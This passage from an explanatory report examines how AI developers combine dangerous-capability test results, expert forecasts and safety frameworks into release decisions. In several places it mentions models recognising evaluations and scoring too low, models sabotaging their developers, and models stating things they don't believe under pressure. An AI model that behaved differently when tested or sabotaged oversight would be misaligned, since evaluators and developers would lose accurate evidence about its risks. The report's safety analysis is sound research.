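Because the shared cause makes more of the crossings happen together, it lowers the probability that the model crosses at least one threshold from 18.5 to 12.6 per cent and raises the probability that it crosses all four from less than one in 100,000 to about one in 390. When successes are positively correlated, assuming independence therefore understates the chance of completing a chain and overstates the chance of crossing at least one threshold.

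Assuming independence can understate the probability far more for a chain of steps than for a set of thresholds. For a chain of four steps at 50 per cent each, it gives 6 per cent when the true figure could be as high as 50. For four thresholds at 5 per cent each, it gives 18.5 per cent when the true figure can't exceed 20. A developer that knows nothing about the correlation can therefore add up the threshold probabilities and be sure of not understating the chance of crossing at least one, though it may hold back a safe model. To keep the sum below 5 per cent, the four probabilities would have to average less than 1.25 per cent, and the tests would need to be much larger.

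Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models shows the same pattern. The chance of finding at least one false difference in the six comparisons between models was 19 per cent. It would have been 26.5 per cent if the comparisons had been independent, but comparisons that share a model tend to produce false differences together.

A shared cause also means that evidence about one threshold changes the probabilities for the others. In the example, if further testing shows that the model has crossed the cyber threshold, the probability that it has crossed the biology threshold rises from 5 to 32 per cent without any new biology test. If testing rules out the cyber threshold, that probability falls from 5 to only 3.6 per cent. A gate that treats each domain separately would not account for this and might keep a biology rule-out that no longer holds.

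Results can also be correlated for reasons other than the model's ability. If evaluators used poor tools in all four domains, or if the model recognised the tests, every result would be too low. Agreement among four reassuring results is weaker evidence when all four could have the same fault.

### Evidence for a general ability

How strongly threshold crossings move together depends partly on whether one general ability lies behind success in different fields. A common-factor model expresses this idea as

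score on benchmark j = λⱼ × g + eⱼ

Here g is the model's general ability, λⱼ (the loading) is how strongly the score on benchmark j depends on it, and eⱼ is the part of the score specific to that benchmark. If all the scores and g have the same spread, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 would have a correlation of 0.81. An item response model applies a similar idea to single tasks.

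Many studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that this method does not separately model error specific to one benchmark, such as error caused by a confusing answer format. Some of that error can end up in the estimate of ability.

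In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used principal components of benchmark scores to describe models' capabilities and predict other results, including how well models would perform as agents. Later work has mostly found one dominant factor, though estimates of its size vary a lot. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component accounts for about half the variation in the data behind Epoch's capabilities index. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

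Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard. Across the 96 model configurations with results for all 12 benchmarks, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variation. Some configurations were the same model with different reasoning settings, but the first component was even more dominant when Zhu kept only one version of each model.

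One factor still doesn't capture everything. Four of Zhu's benchmarks stand in for paid professional work or agentic tasks. On average, a single index built from the other benchmarks predicted 77 per cent of the variation in each of these four, and three factors predicted only 81 per cent. With another class of prediction method, three factors did worse than one. Epoch AI found a weak second component, which it named "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest on it. These models were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics.

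Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the main factor. One underlying ability may improve everything at once, or many separate abilities may rise together because developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the difference matters for a deployment gate. If developers improve each skill separately, a company could make a model much better at cyber tasks without moving it closer to a biology threshold. Epoch AI reads Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation.

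### Why dangerous domains are harder to judge

These studies use general benchmarks, so their correlations are only a rough proxy for correlations between dangerous capabilities. They also compare many models, while a deployment gate applies to one.

Correlations between benchmarks look stronger when the models compared vary widely. Epoch AI notes of its own figures that a 2019 model will do worse than a 2025 model on almost any test. It found a median rank correlation between benchmarks of 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor. Adjusting the scores for date lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for the change ran from a five-point rise to a 33-point fall.

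A developer with a new model already knows its release date and usually has a good estimate of its general ability. The developer is less sure how far the model's skill in each dangerous domain departs from what its general ability would predict. These departures may be almost unrelated across domains, even if scores across all models are strongly correlated, in which case it may be reasonable to treat them as independent. The general factor matters most when a model's general ability could differ from what the developer expects, as in the example with the 10 per cent chance of unexpected strength.

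CSIS argues that the danger from models grows at different rates in different domains. Cyber operations take place entirely on computers, and developers can easily check the results in training, whereas biological and nuclear weapons also need materials and physical work. A steady rise in one general ability could therefore take a model over a cyber threshold long before a biological one.

Estimating correlations directly would require results from many models on the same dangerous-capability tests. Any one test has results for only a few models, and developers keep much of the test material secret because it could help attackers. Small samples give very poor estimates. Epoch AI required only five shared models for each pair of benchmarks. With five models and an observed correlation of 0.73, an approximate 95 per cent interval runs from −0.4 to 0.98. With 20 models, it runs from about 0.4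 to 0.9. Models from one company tend to resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is greater than these intervals suggest.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) shows that a summary of such data can mislead. Its first component accounts for 90 per cent of the variation across five benchmarks, but in its larger set of benchmarks, the correlation between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge, is only 0.04. That figure may be due to chance because few models have scores on both tests, or the two skills may be almost separate. A developer would need to know which explanation is correct before assuming that programming and scientific knowledge rise together.

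Evaluators can sometimes make a release decision without knowing the correlation precisely. Suppose they represent their uncertainty about ability in the four domains with normal distributions, and give each threshold a 5 per cent probability of being crossed. The probability that the model crosses at least one threshold is then about 15 per cent if the correlation between abilities is 0.4, 12 per cent if it is 0.73, and 9 per cent if it is 0.9. A 20 per cent limit on this probability would allow release in all three cases, and a 5 per cent limit would prevent it. With a 10 per cent limit, the decision would depend on the correlation, which nobody has measured well.

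## Turning scores into probabilities through expert judgement

A capability threshold describes what a model would let someone do in the world. Evaluators would still have to judge this from the model's performance, even if they knew its success rate on every task.

Insurers can base such judgements on records, for example by checking a flood-risk model against past floods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no comparable record of past AI models' test scores and which models turned out to be dangerous. The catastrophes in question haven't happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Even the baseline of what attackers can do without AI is getting harder to measure, because attackers increasingly use it.

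Evaluators therefore turn to structured expert elicitation, a set of procedures for getting probabilities from specialists and combining them. The US nuclear regulator uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. Jackson and colleagues think its use in AI is growing partly to make up for tests that don't measure what is needed to estimate risk.

### A pilot with one step of a cyberattack

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, ran a small pilot of the method in early 2025. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a scenario in which a cybercrime group sends targeted emails to a large American company, installs malware, spreads through the network and steals data or demands a ransom. It divides the scenario into the number of such groups, the attempts each makes in a year, three steps that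 must succeed in turn, and the damage from a successful attack. The pilot covered one step, creating and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that, without AI, the group had a 25 per cent chance of succeeding at this step.

To show the experts what an AI model could do, the researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks that records how long the fastest human team took on each. For each task, they asked the experts to suppose it was the hardest the model could solve and to estimate the group's chance of creating the malware with that model's help.

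The experts had seven and a half minutes to read about each task and make an estimate alone, five minutes for discussion and two and a half to revise their estimates. The discussion was meant to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and the experts didn't have to agree. After the discussion, one expert lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75 to 30 per cent.

Eleven of the 20 people invited accepted, but some dropped out, and the researchers excluded two who had misread the question. That left five complete sets of estimates, three from one discussion group and two from another. The table shows the averages of these participants' revised estimates.

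| Fastest human time on the hardest task the AI solves | Group A | Group B | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25 per cent to 30–35 per cent, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65 per cent. The second range is wide largely because the groups disagreed. Group A reasoned that many crime groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve such hard problems would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that the tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. An uplift study might settle this disagreement, but more capture-the-flag tasks would not.

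The discussion may have widened the split. On the four-hour task, the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points before the discussion to 25 after it, mostly because one member of group A raised their estimate from 40 to 55 per cent. Estimates within each group were then so close that the five experts provide little more information than two independent experts would.

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a doubling of the crime group's chance of success, from 25 to 50 per cent, and its new model can solve tasks up to the four-hour one. The five experts' estimates of the group's chance of success with this model average 48 per cent, just below the threshold, but three of the estimates are above 50 per cent. If each expert is equally likely to be right and has no doubt about the estimate, the probability that the model crosses the threshold is 60 per cent. If each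 estimate has a typical error of 10 percentage points, that probability is about 49 per cent. A gate that used the average would pass this model, but one with a 5 or 10 per cent limit on the crossing probability would stop it.

### Pooling experts who disagree

Experts' probabilities can be combined in several ways. The mean adds them up and divides by the number of experts, and the median takes the middle one. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n experts' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability.

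The table applies all three to the estimates for the four-hour task (33, 33, 55, 60 and 60 per cent) and to an invented panel whose members put a model's crossing probability at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 40 per cent.

| Method | Four-hour task | Invented panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 48% | 10% |
| Median | 55% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 48% | 4.5% |

With a 5 per cent limit, the model would fail on the invented panel's mean but pass on its median and geometric mean. The mean is high because one expert answered 40 per cent. If that expert had answered 90 per cent, the mean would double to 20 per cent and the median would not change. The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because a single answer of zero makes the pooled probability zero.

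Random errors in experts' estimates push their mean towards 50 per cent. When the true probability is 1 per cent, for example, an expert can overestimate it by 20 points but can't underestimate it by more than one. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* makes this argument and notes that the median avoids the problem, as arguably does the average of log odds, which is equivalent to the geometric mean of odds.

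Some forecasters go further and push the pooled figure away from 50 per cent by raising the odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, the invented panel's 4.5 per cent becomes 1 per cent. This makes sense if each expert holds a different piece of the evidence, because together they know more than any of them alone. It makes much less sense when the experts have read the same few studies. In a release decision, it would also lower the small probabilities that matter most.

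The better method depends on why the experts disagree. If their differences are mostly noise, the median or the geometric mean is likely to be more accurate. In the SaferAI pilot, however, the experts held two incompatible views of what the test measures. If the developer can't tell which view is right, the mean is better because it gives weight to both. A developer should at least publish the individual estimates, so others can see whether the decision depends on the pooling method.

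### From one step to a whole scenario

In December 2025, SaferAI extended the approach to nine complete attack scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected loss from each as

annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

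Risk modellers can divide the probability that an attack succeeds into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and ask experts for the chance of each step given success at the one before. If 100 attackers each make four attempts a year, with a 2 per cent success rate and $500,000 of damage per success, the expected loss is $4 million a year. If AI increased each of these four factors by half, the expected loss would rise to about $20 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert who sets every factor 30 per cent too low will underestimate the loss by about three quarters.

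The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out how to carry the experts' uncertainty through this calculation. For each factor, an expert gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and says how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. Analysts fit a curve to these answers. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. If a developer's threshold were a tripling of expected losses, the probability of crossing it would be the share of results above that level.

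Using one expert's values for a whole draw matters because an expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the rest. Suppose an attack has three steps, and one expert gives each a 60 per cent chance of success while another gives each 20 per cent. Their figures for the whole attack are 21.6 and 0.8 per cent, which average 11.2 per cent. Averaging the two experts at each step instead would give 40 per cent per step and 6.4 per cent for the whole attack.

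Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert. There were two rounds of estimation, with a discussion in between. To save effort, SaferAI didn't ask how AI would change steps that already succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time.

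For the other scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI raises total risk could differ more than tenfold. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI model, which makes no sense when the stronger model can do everything the weaker one can.

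Expected losses were higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of that fall is probably an artefact, because the baseline figures allowed for rare, very large values and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower ranges. This lowered the average even when the experts expected AI to make little difference. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and consider them more useful for comparisons, such as identifying which steps of an attack AI helps with most.

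### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The largest study of this kind in biology, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. The respondents directly estimated the probability of the final harm, a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised their estimates for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities.

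The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 per cent. The median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests the ability to work out why laboratory experiments went wrong. It was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median fell back to 0.4 per cent if companies also kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

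Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But when the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken at face value, the median expert's estimates therefore imply an annual risk of 1.5 per cent, five times the baseline.

But an expert who thought this result was at least five years away may have imagined a model that could also do many other things. If AI reached the result early because the test was easier for it than expected, the result is weaker evidence of danger. Such conditional estimates are therefore most reliable when the condition is met roughly as the expert imagined.

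A median also doesn't give the probability of crossing a threshold. A developer whose threshold was a doubling of the annual risk would need each expert's probability that the risk would at least double.

### Checking the experts against a result

Nobody can yet check forecasts of catastrophe, but a laboratory trial allowed a test of the judgement behind them. Before the results of Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial with novices were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many participants would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts:

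| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only four people in the AI group succeeded, so the observed success rate is imprecise, but its 95 per cent Wilson interval ends at about 13 per cent, below all three median forecasts. The virologists were furthest off mainly because they overestimated novices in general. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, close to the superforecasters' eight. The ranking of the groups is also somewhat uncertain because the samples were small.

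In the epidemic study, forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test. Here they overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. These errors would push a release decision in opposite directions, so a developer can't correct expert estimates with one standard adjustment.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and gave new estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The range of estimates also narrowed a lot, which Parry and colleagues take as growing consensus. But the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, and estimates can converge without becoming more accurate.

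### Anchoring, shared errors and false precision

Experts tend to stay close to a number they have already seen. The pilot gave every expert the 25 per cent baseline and showed the tasks from easiest to hardest, and some participants felt that this order pushed their estimates up each time. SaferAI ran a small check on a related problem, whether experts simply accept the baseline figures they review. It falsified three of the 12 probabilities sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them, and the expert rejected all three. This result is encouraging, but the check involved only one expert. Giving different experts the tasks in different orders would be an easy way to measure the effect of order.

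Pooling can't remove an error that all the experts share, and the laboratory trial shows that 77 people from three backgrounds can err in the same direction. A mixed panel still helps when the groups' errors differ. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier forecasting tournament gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from engineered pathogens than biorisk experts did, so a developer's estimate would have depended on which group it consulted. Simulated experts are a poor remedy for shared errors, because personas of one AI model are likely to share its blind spots. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI models to estimate the danger from AI models is circular, especially if the models become able to recognise when they are part of a safety assessment.

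Detailed risk models can also look more exact than they are. Ten factors have 45 pairwise correlations, but most current models assume that the factors are independent. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants doubted whether the available data justified so much detail. Estimates of the inputs also often differ very widely. Before the trial's results came out, the middle half of the forecasts of outbreak risk ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200.

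SaferAI replies that numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, which a phrase such as "significant uplift" does not. An analyst can also vary each input across its plausible range to see whether the decision changes. The lack of precision matters little unless the decision changes, in which case the developer knows to study that input next. In the pilot, that input would be the link between capture-the-flag tasks and real malware.

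A developer may also benefit from a low risk estimate. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that a fixed limit on risk can encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. A company using an expert panel could do this by choosing the experts, question wording or pooling method to suit. Fixing all three before testing would reduce the temptation, as it would with the choice of a prior. Letting an outside body run the panel would also help.

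## How published safety frameworks combine test results

Expert panels can turn test scores into probabilities, but the leading developers' published policies don't require this. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compare each model with capability thresholds one domain at a time. Senior staff weigh test results alongside expert opinion and other evidence, then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or might have. None of the three companies decides whether to release a model using one mean score across domains, and averages mostly influence when they test again. None has published how high the probability of crossing a threshold would have to be for it to hold a model back.

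### From fixed tests to arguments

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, used more numbers than the current one. It relied on tests chosen in advance and a sixfold safety margin, measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Because Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute, this left a factor of 1.5 for delays and errors.

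Anthropic dropped both the tests chosen in advance and the safety margin in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be triggered far below the level of real concern. The most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic concluded that the science of evaluation was too immature to specify the margin's exact size.

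Under the replacement rule, in the version in force from May 2025, Anthropic treated a new model as having crossed a threshold unless staff could rule that out by showing that the model was far enough below it. A model with a mean score below the threshold but a 19 per cent crossing probability, like the one that solved eight of 20 tasks, would probably have failed this test. The rule therefore worked more like a limit on crossing probability than a cut-off on the mean, although Anthropic never said how small the probability had to be.

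Rule-outs have since become harder to support with tests. Companies justify releases partly by citing upper bounds on risk, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that benchmarks may soon be unable to provide those bounds.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, leaves the choice of tests open. Anthropic still specifies the dangerous capabilities in advance, but says it can't yet give much detail on which evaluations will show that a model has them. It recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments.

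The policy has four thresholds, each with its own comparison. One covers known types of chemical and biological weapons, and a model meets it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another, for new types, is based on comparing a well-funded team that has the model with the same team without it, which would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. For this comparison, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI of 2023 as the baseline, so that it doesn't rise each time a company releases a stronger model.

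The third threshold applies once it is "plausible" that an AI system with wide access to sensitive assets could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. This is a low bar, because the threshold applies whenever a developer cannot dismiss the possibility. Anthropic gives no figure for how probable this must be to count as plausible.

### A threshold based on the pace of progress

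Anthropic's fourth threshold, for automated AI research, is the only one that uses an aggregate measure of ability. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if overall AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably in part because research has been automated.

Dramatic acceleration means that general capabilities improve at twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a doubled rate would multiply it by 81 in a year.

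Whether progress has doubled depends on the baseline. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and the rate has been 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. Progress has therefore already more than doubled from the first rate, but it would have to reach 28 points a year to double from the second. Anthropic also requires that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. This should exclude a jump caused by a new training method, but the two causes may be hard to separate when AI helps to find the new method. Anthropic's policy names no measure of general capability, although the company used a version of the ECI in earlier safety evaluations.

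In July, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress doesn't meet the acceleration condition, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasons that such a trend may well continue without accelerating. A company could therefore automate much of its research without meeting this condition if its other sources of progress weakened at the same time. The automation could then meet only the condition about replacing staff.

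### Periodic reports instead of a test for each release

Anthropic combines its findings in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, not with each new model. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already assessed. Each report discusses the threats one by one, including whether Anthropic's models have crossed the relevant thresholds, and then assesses the overall risk. If Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks, the report must also explain why. Anthropic's policy has no formula for combining the separate threats into the overall assessment, and doesn't require a number for either.

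The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report if its case depends heavily on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger that Anthropic's models add to the danger other companies' models already pose. An outside review is required if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and redacts important information, or if the Trust requests one.

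Crossing a threshold has weaker consequences than it did in 2025. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It promises to delay development or release only if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and no strong argument that the risk is contained, or if all its close competitors have strong protections that it hasn't yet matched. Anthropic argues that if one careful company pauses, the least careful ones will set the pace. Under this policy, the decision depends on other companies' behaviour as well as on the model's ability, so a precise probability of crossing the threshold would not settle it.

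### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of a policy that also covers Google DeepMind, relies on early warning of critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Google sets each level by tracing the main paths to harm and finding the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause it, so a model that lacks one of those capabilities doesn't reach the level, however high its average score. In April, Google added tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for significant rather than severe risks. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as machine-learning research and misalignment.

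Google uses early warning evaluations to estimate how close a model is to a critical level. It also sets an alert threshold some distance below each critical level, to flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. Google calls this distance a safety buffer, and may use test results, expert opinion and other information to set the threshold.

The buffer has to cover the progress a developer expects between assessments. Suppose a company measures ability by time horizon and assesses its models every six months. If horizons double every seven months, they grow by a factor of 1.8 between assessments, so the alert has to be at about 55 per cent of the critical level. If they double every 3.6 months, the recent pace on METR's tasks, they grow by a factor of 3.2, and the alert has to be below a third of the critical level. The buffer has to be wider still to allow for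 errors in the estimates. Google gives no figure for its buffer, but says it may test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up.

A model that reaches an alert threshold may still be below the critical level, so Google examines how close it is, with internal and external experts as needed, and prepares a response. If the company decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may update the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the original test turned out to be too easy, but it also lets a developer change the threshold after seeing the result, the kind of late argument that Gekker and colleagues want evaluators to avoid. Publishing each change with its reasons would let outsiders judge whether new evidence justified it.

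General benchmark scores help Google decide whether an updated model needs a full assessment. The company looks at the model's origin, size and general performance, and repeats the assessment if there is a material gain that could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. These scores can miss a gain in dangerous skills, but Google says it may also run lighter versions of its early warning evaluations, which would help catch such a gain.

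Google assumes that outsiders may put more effort than its own testers into drawing out dangerous skills. But it doesn't expect anyone to work much harder than Google at using AI for AI research, so to assess that ability it can also look at how much its own research has accelerated.

Google automatically treats a model that reaches no tracked or critical level as an acceptable risk. For a model that reaches a misuse level, its governance bodies consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, what similar public models can do, and how often related harms have occurred. Google admits that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. One condition for accepting a model at the tracked level for research and misalignment is that the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies needed for significant harm. This is the closest the framework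 comes to using a probability, but Google attaches no number to it, and the condition concerns the model's behaviour rather than its ability.

### One condition is enough

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each domain has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

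OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two conditions for the Critical cyber threshold, either of which is enough. The first is that a model can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

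Either condition is enough to cross the threshold, so the limits on an any-threshold probability apply here too. If evaluators gave each condition a 10 per cent chance, the probability of crossing it would be between 10 and 20 per cent.

OpenAI tests models in two stages. It first runs automated evaluations and compares the scores with indicative thresholds, which it sets in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. It can then commission a deeper investigation, such as expert red-teaming or a trial with human participants. The indicative thresholds are somewhat like numerical cut-offs, but passing one only prompts further judgement. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, reviews all the evidence and recommends a finding. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework has no rule for weighting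 one test against another and sets no maximum probability of crossing a capability threshold.

OpenAI can act before it confirms that a model meets a capability threshold. In August 2026, it announced that, after evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, then an unreleased model, and it immediately tightened internal controls. By September, it had more evidence and concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

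OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a need for an approach that goes beyond the current version and connects safeguards across training and deployment. The reasons were Astra's ability and the break-in at Hugging Face, both of which created risks inside the company before any release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, therefore divides safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A check made only at public release would come too late for the first two stages.

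It is not entirely clear who now prepares the evidence. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains. This dispute matters more in a system that relies on expert judgement than it would under a fixed numerical rule, because the quality of the judgement depends on the people who supply it.

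### Two companies with numerical cut-offs

A few developers have put score thresholds in their policies. In 2024 Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, based its threshold on a single benchmark. If one of its models scored above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the company would add a full programme of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy before developing the model much further or releasing it publicly.

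A score of 50 per cent triggered checks on whether a model was safe, but didn't decide the result. By January 2025 this trigger was already out of date, because DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, was scoring about 66 per cent and 50 per cent no longer marked a model at the frontier. A trigger of this kind needs regular replacement and can't show which dangerous skill a model has gained.

xAI adopted a limit on behaviour in its risk management framework of August 2025. To be acceptable for release, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for help with things such as biological or chemical weapons. A second limit required a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models state things they don't believe when put under pressure.

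Both are limits on an average, and neither measures dangerous ability. A model able to explain how to build a weapon could pass because it refuses to do so, while one with almost no such ability could fail because it gives poor answers instead of refusing. An answer rate just below 5 per cent also gives limited protection against repeated attempts. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded. And if questions about one type of weapon made up 4 per cent of the test, a model could answer all of them and still pass, provided it refused nearly everything else. A separate limit for each type of weapon would prevent this.

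### What the law requires

European and Californian rules require developers to define thresholds but let them choose the numbers. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The tiers must refer to capabilities and can also use risk estimates. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached, so that a higher threshold always remains.

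The Code goes further than company policies on probability. Signatories must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, then decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. They must also allow a safety margin for the limits of their evidence. The estimates can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or purely qualitative, so a company can comply with a word such as "low". The Code sets no maximum probability that applies to all signatories, and it does not prescribe a way to combine the separate risks into the overall one.

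California's SB 53, a transparency law in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It covers risks that are "foreseeable and material" but attaches no probability to those words. It constrains developers mainly by requiring them to follow the frameworks they publish.

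SB 53 also uses a compute threshold, counting a model as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer. On those figures, the law's definition would exclude some of the year's most capable models, which is a large gap for a first filter, even though compute is easier to measure than ability.

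### Limits based on pretraining loss

In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a different kind of limit, one on a single aggregate measure of progress. It would apply to the training of new models as well as their release. The measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. For a sample of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

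Perplexity is e raised to the power L, so loss is also called log-perplexity. A lower value of either is better. A loss of 0.69 in natural logarithms means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one half. Pretraining loss is itself a mean over a very large number of next-token predictions.

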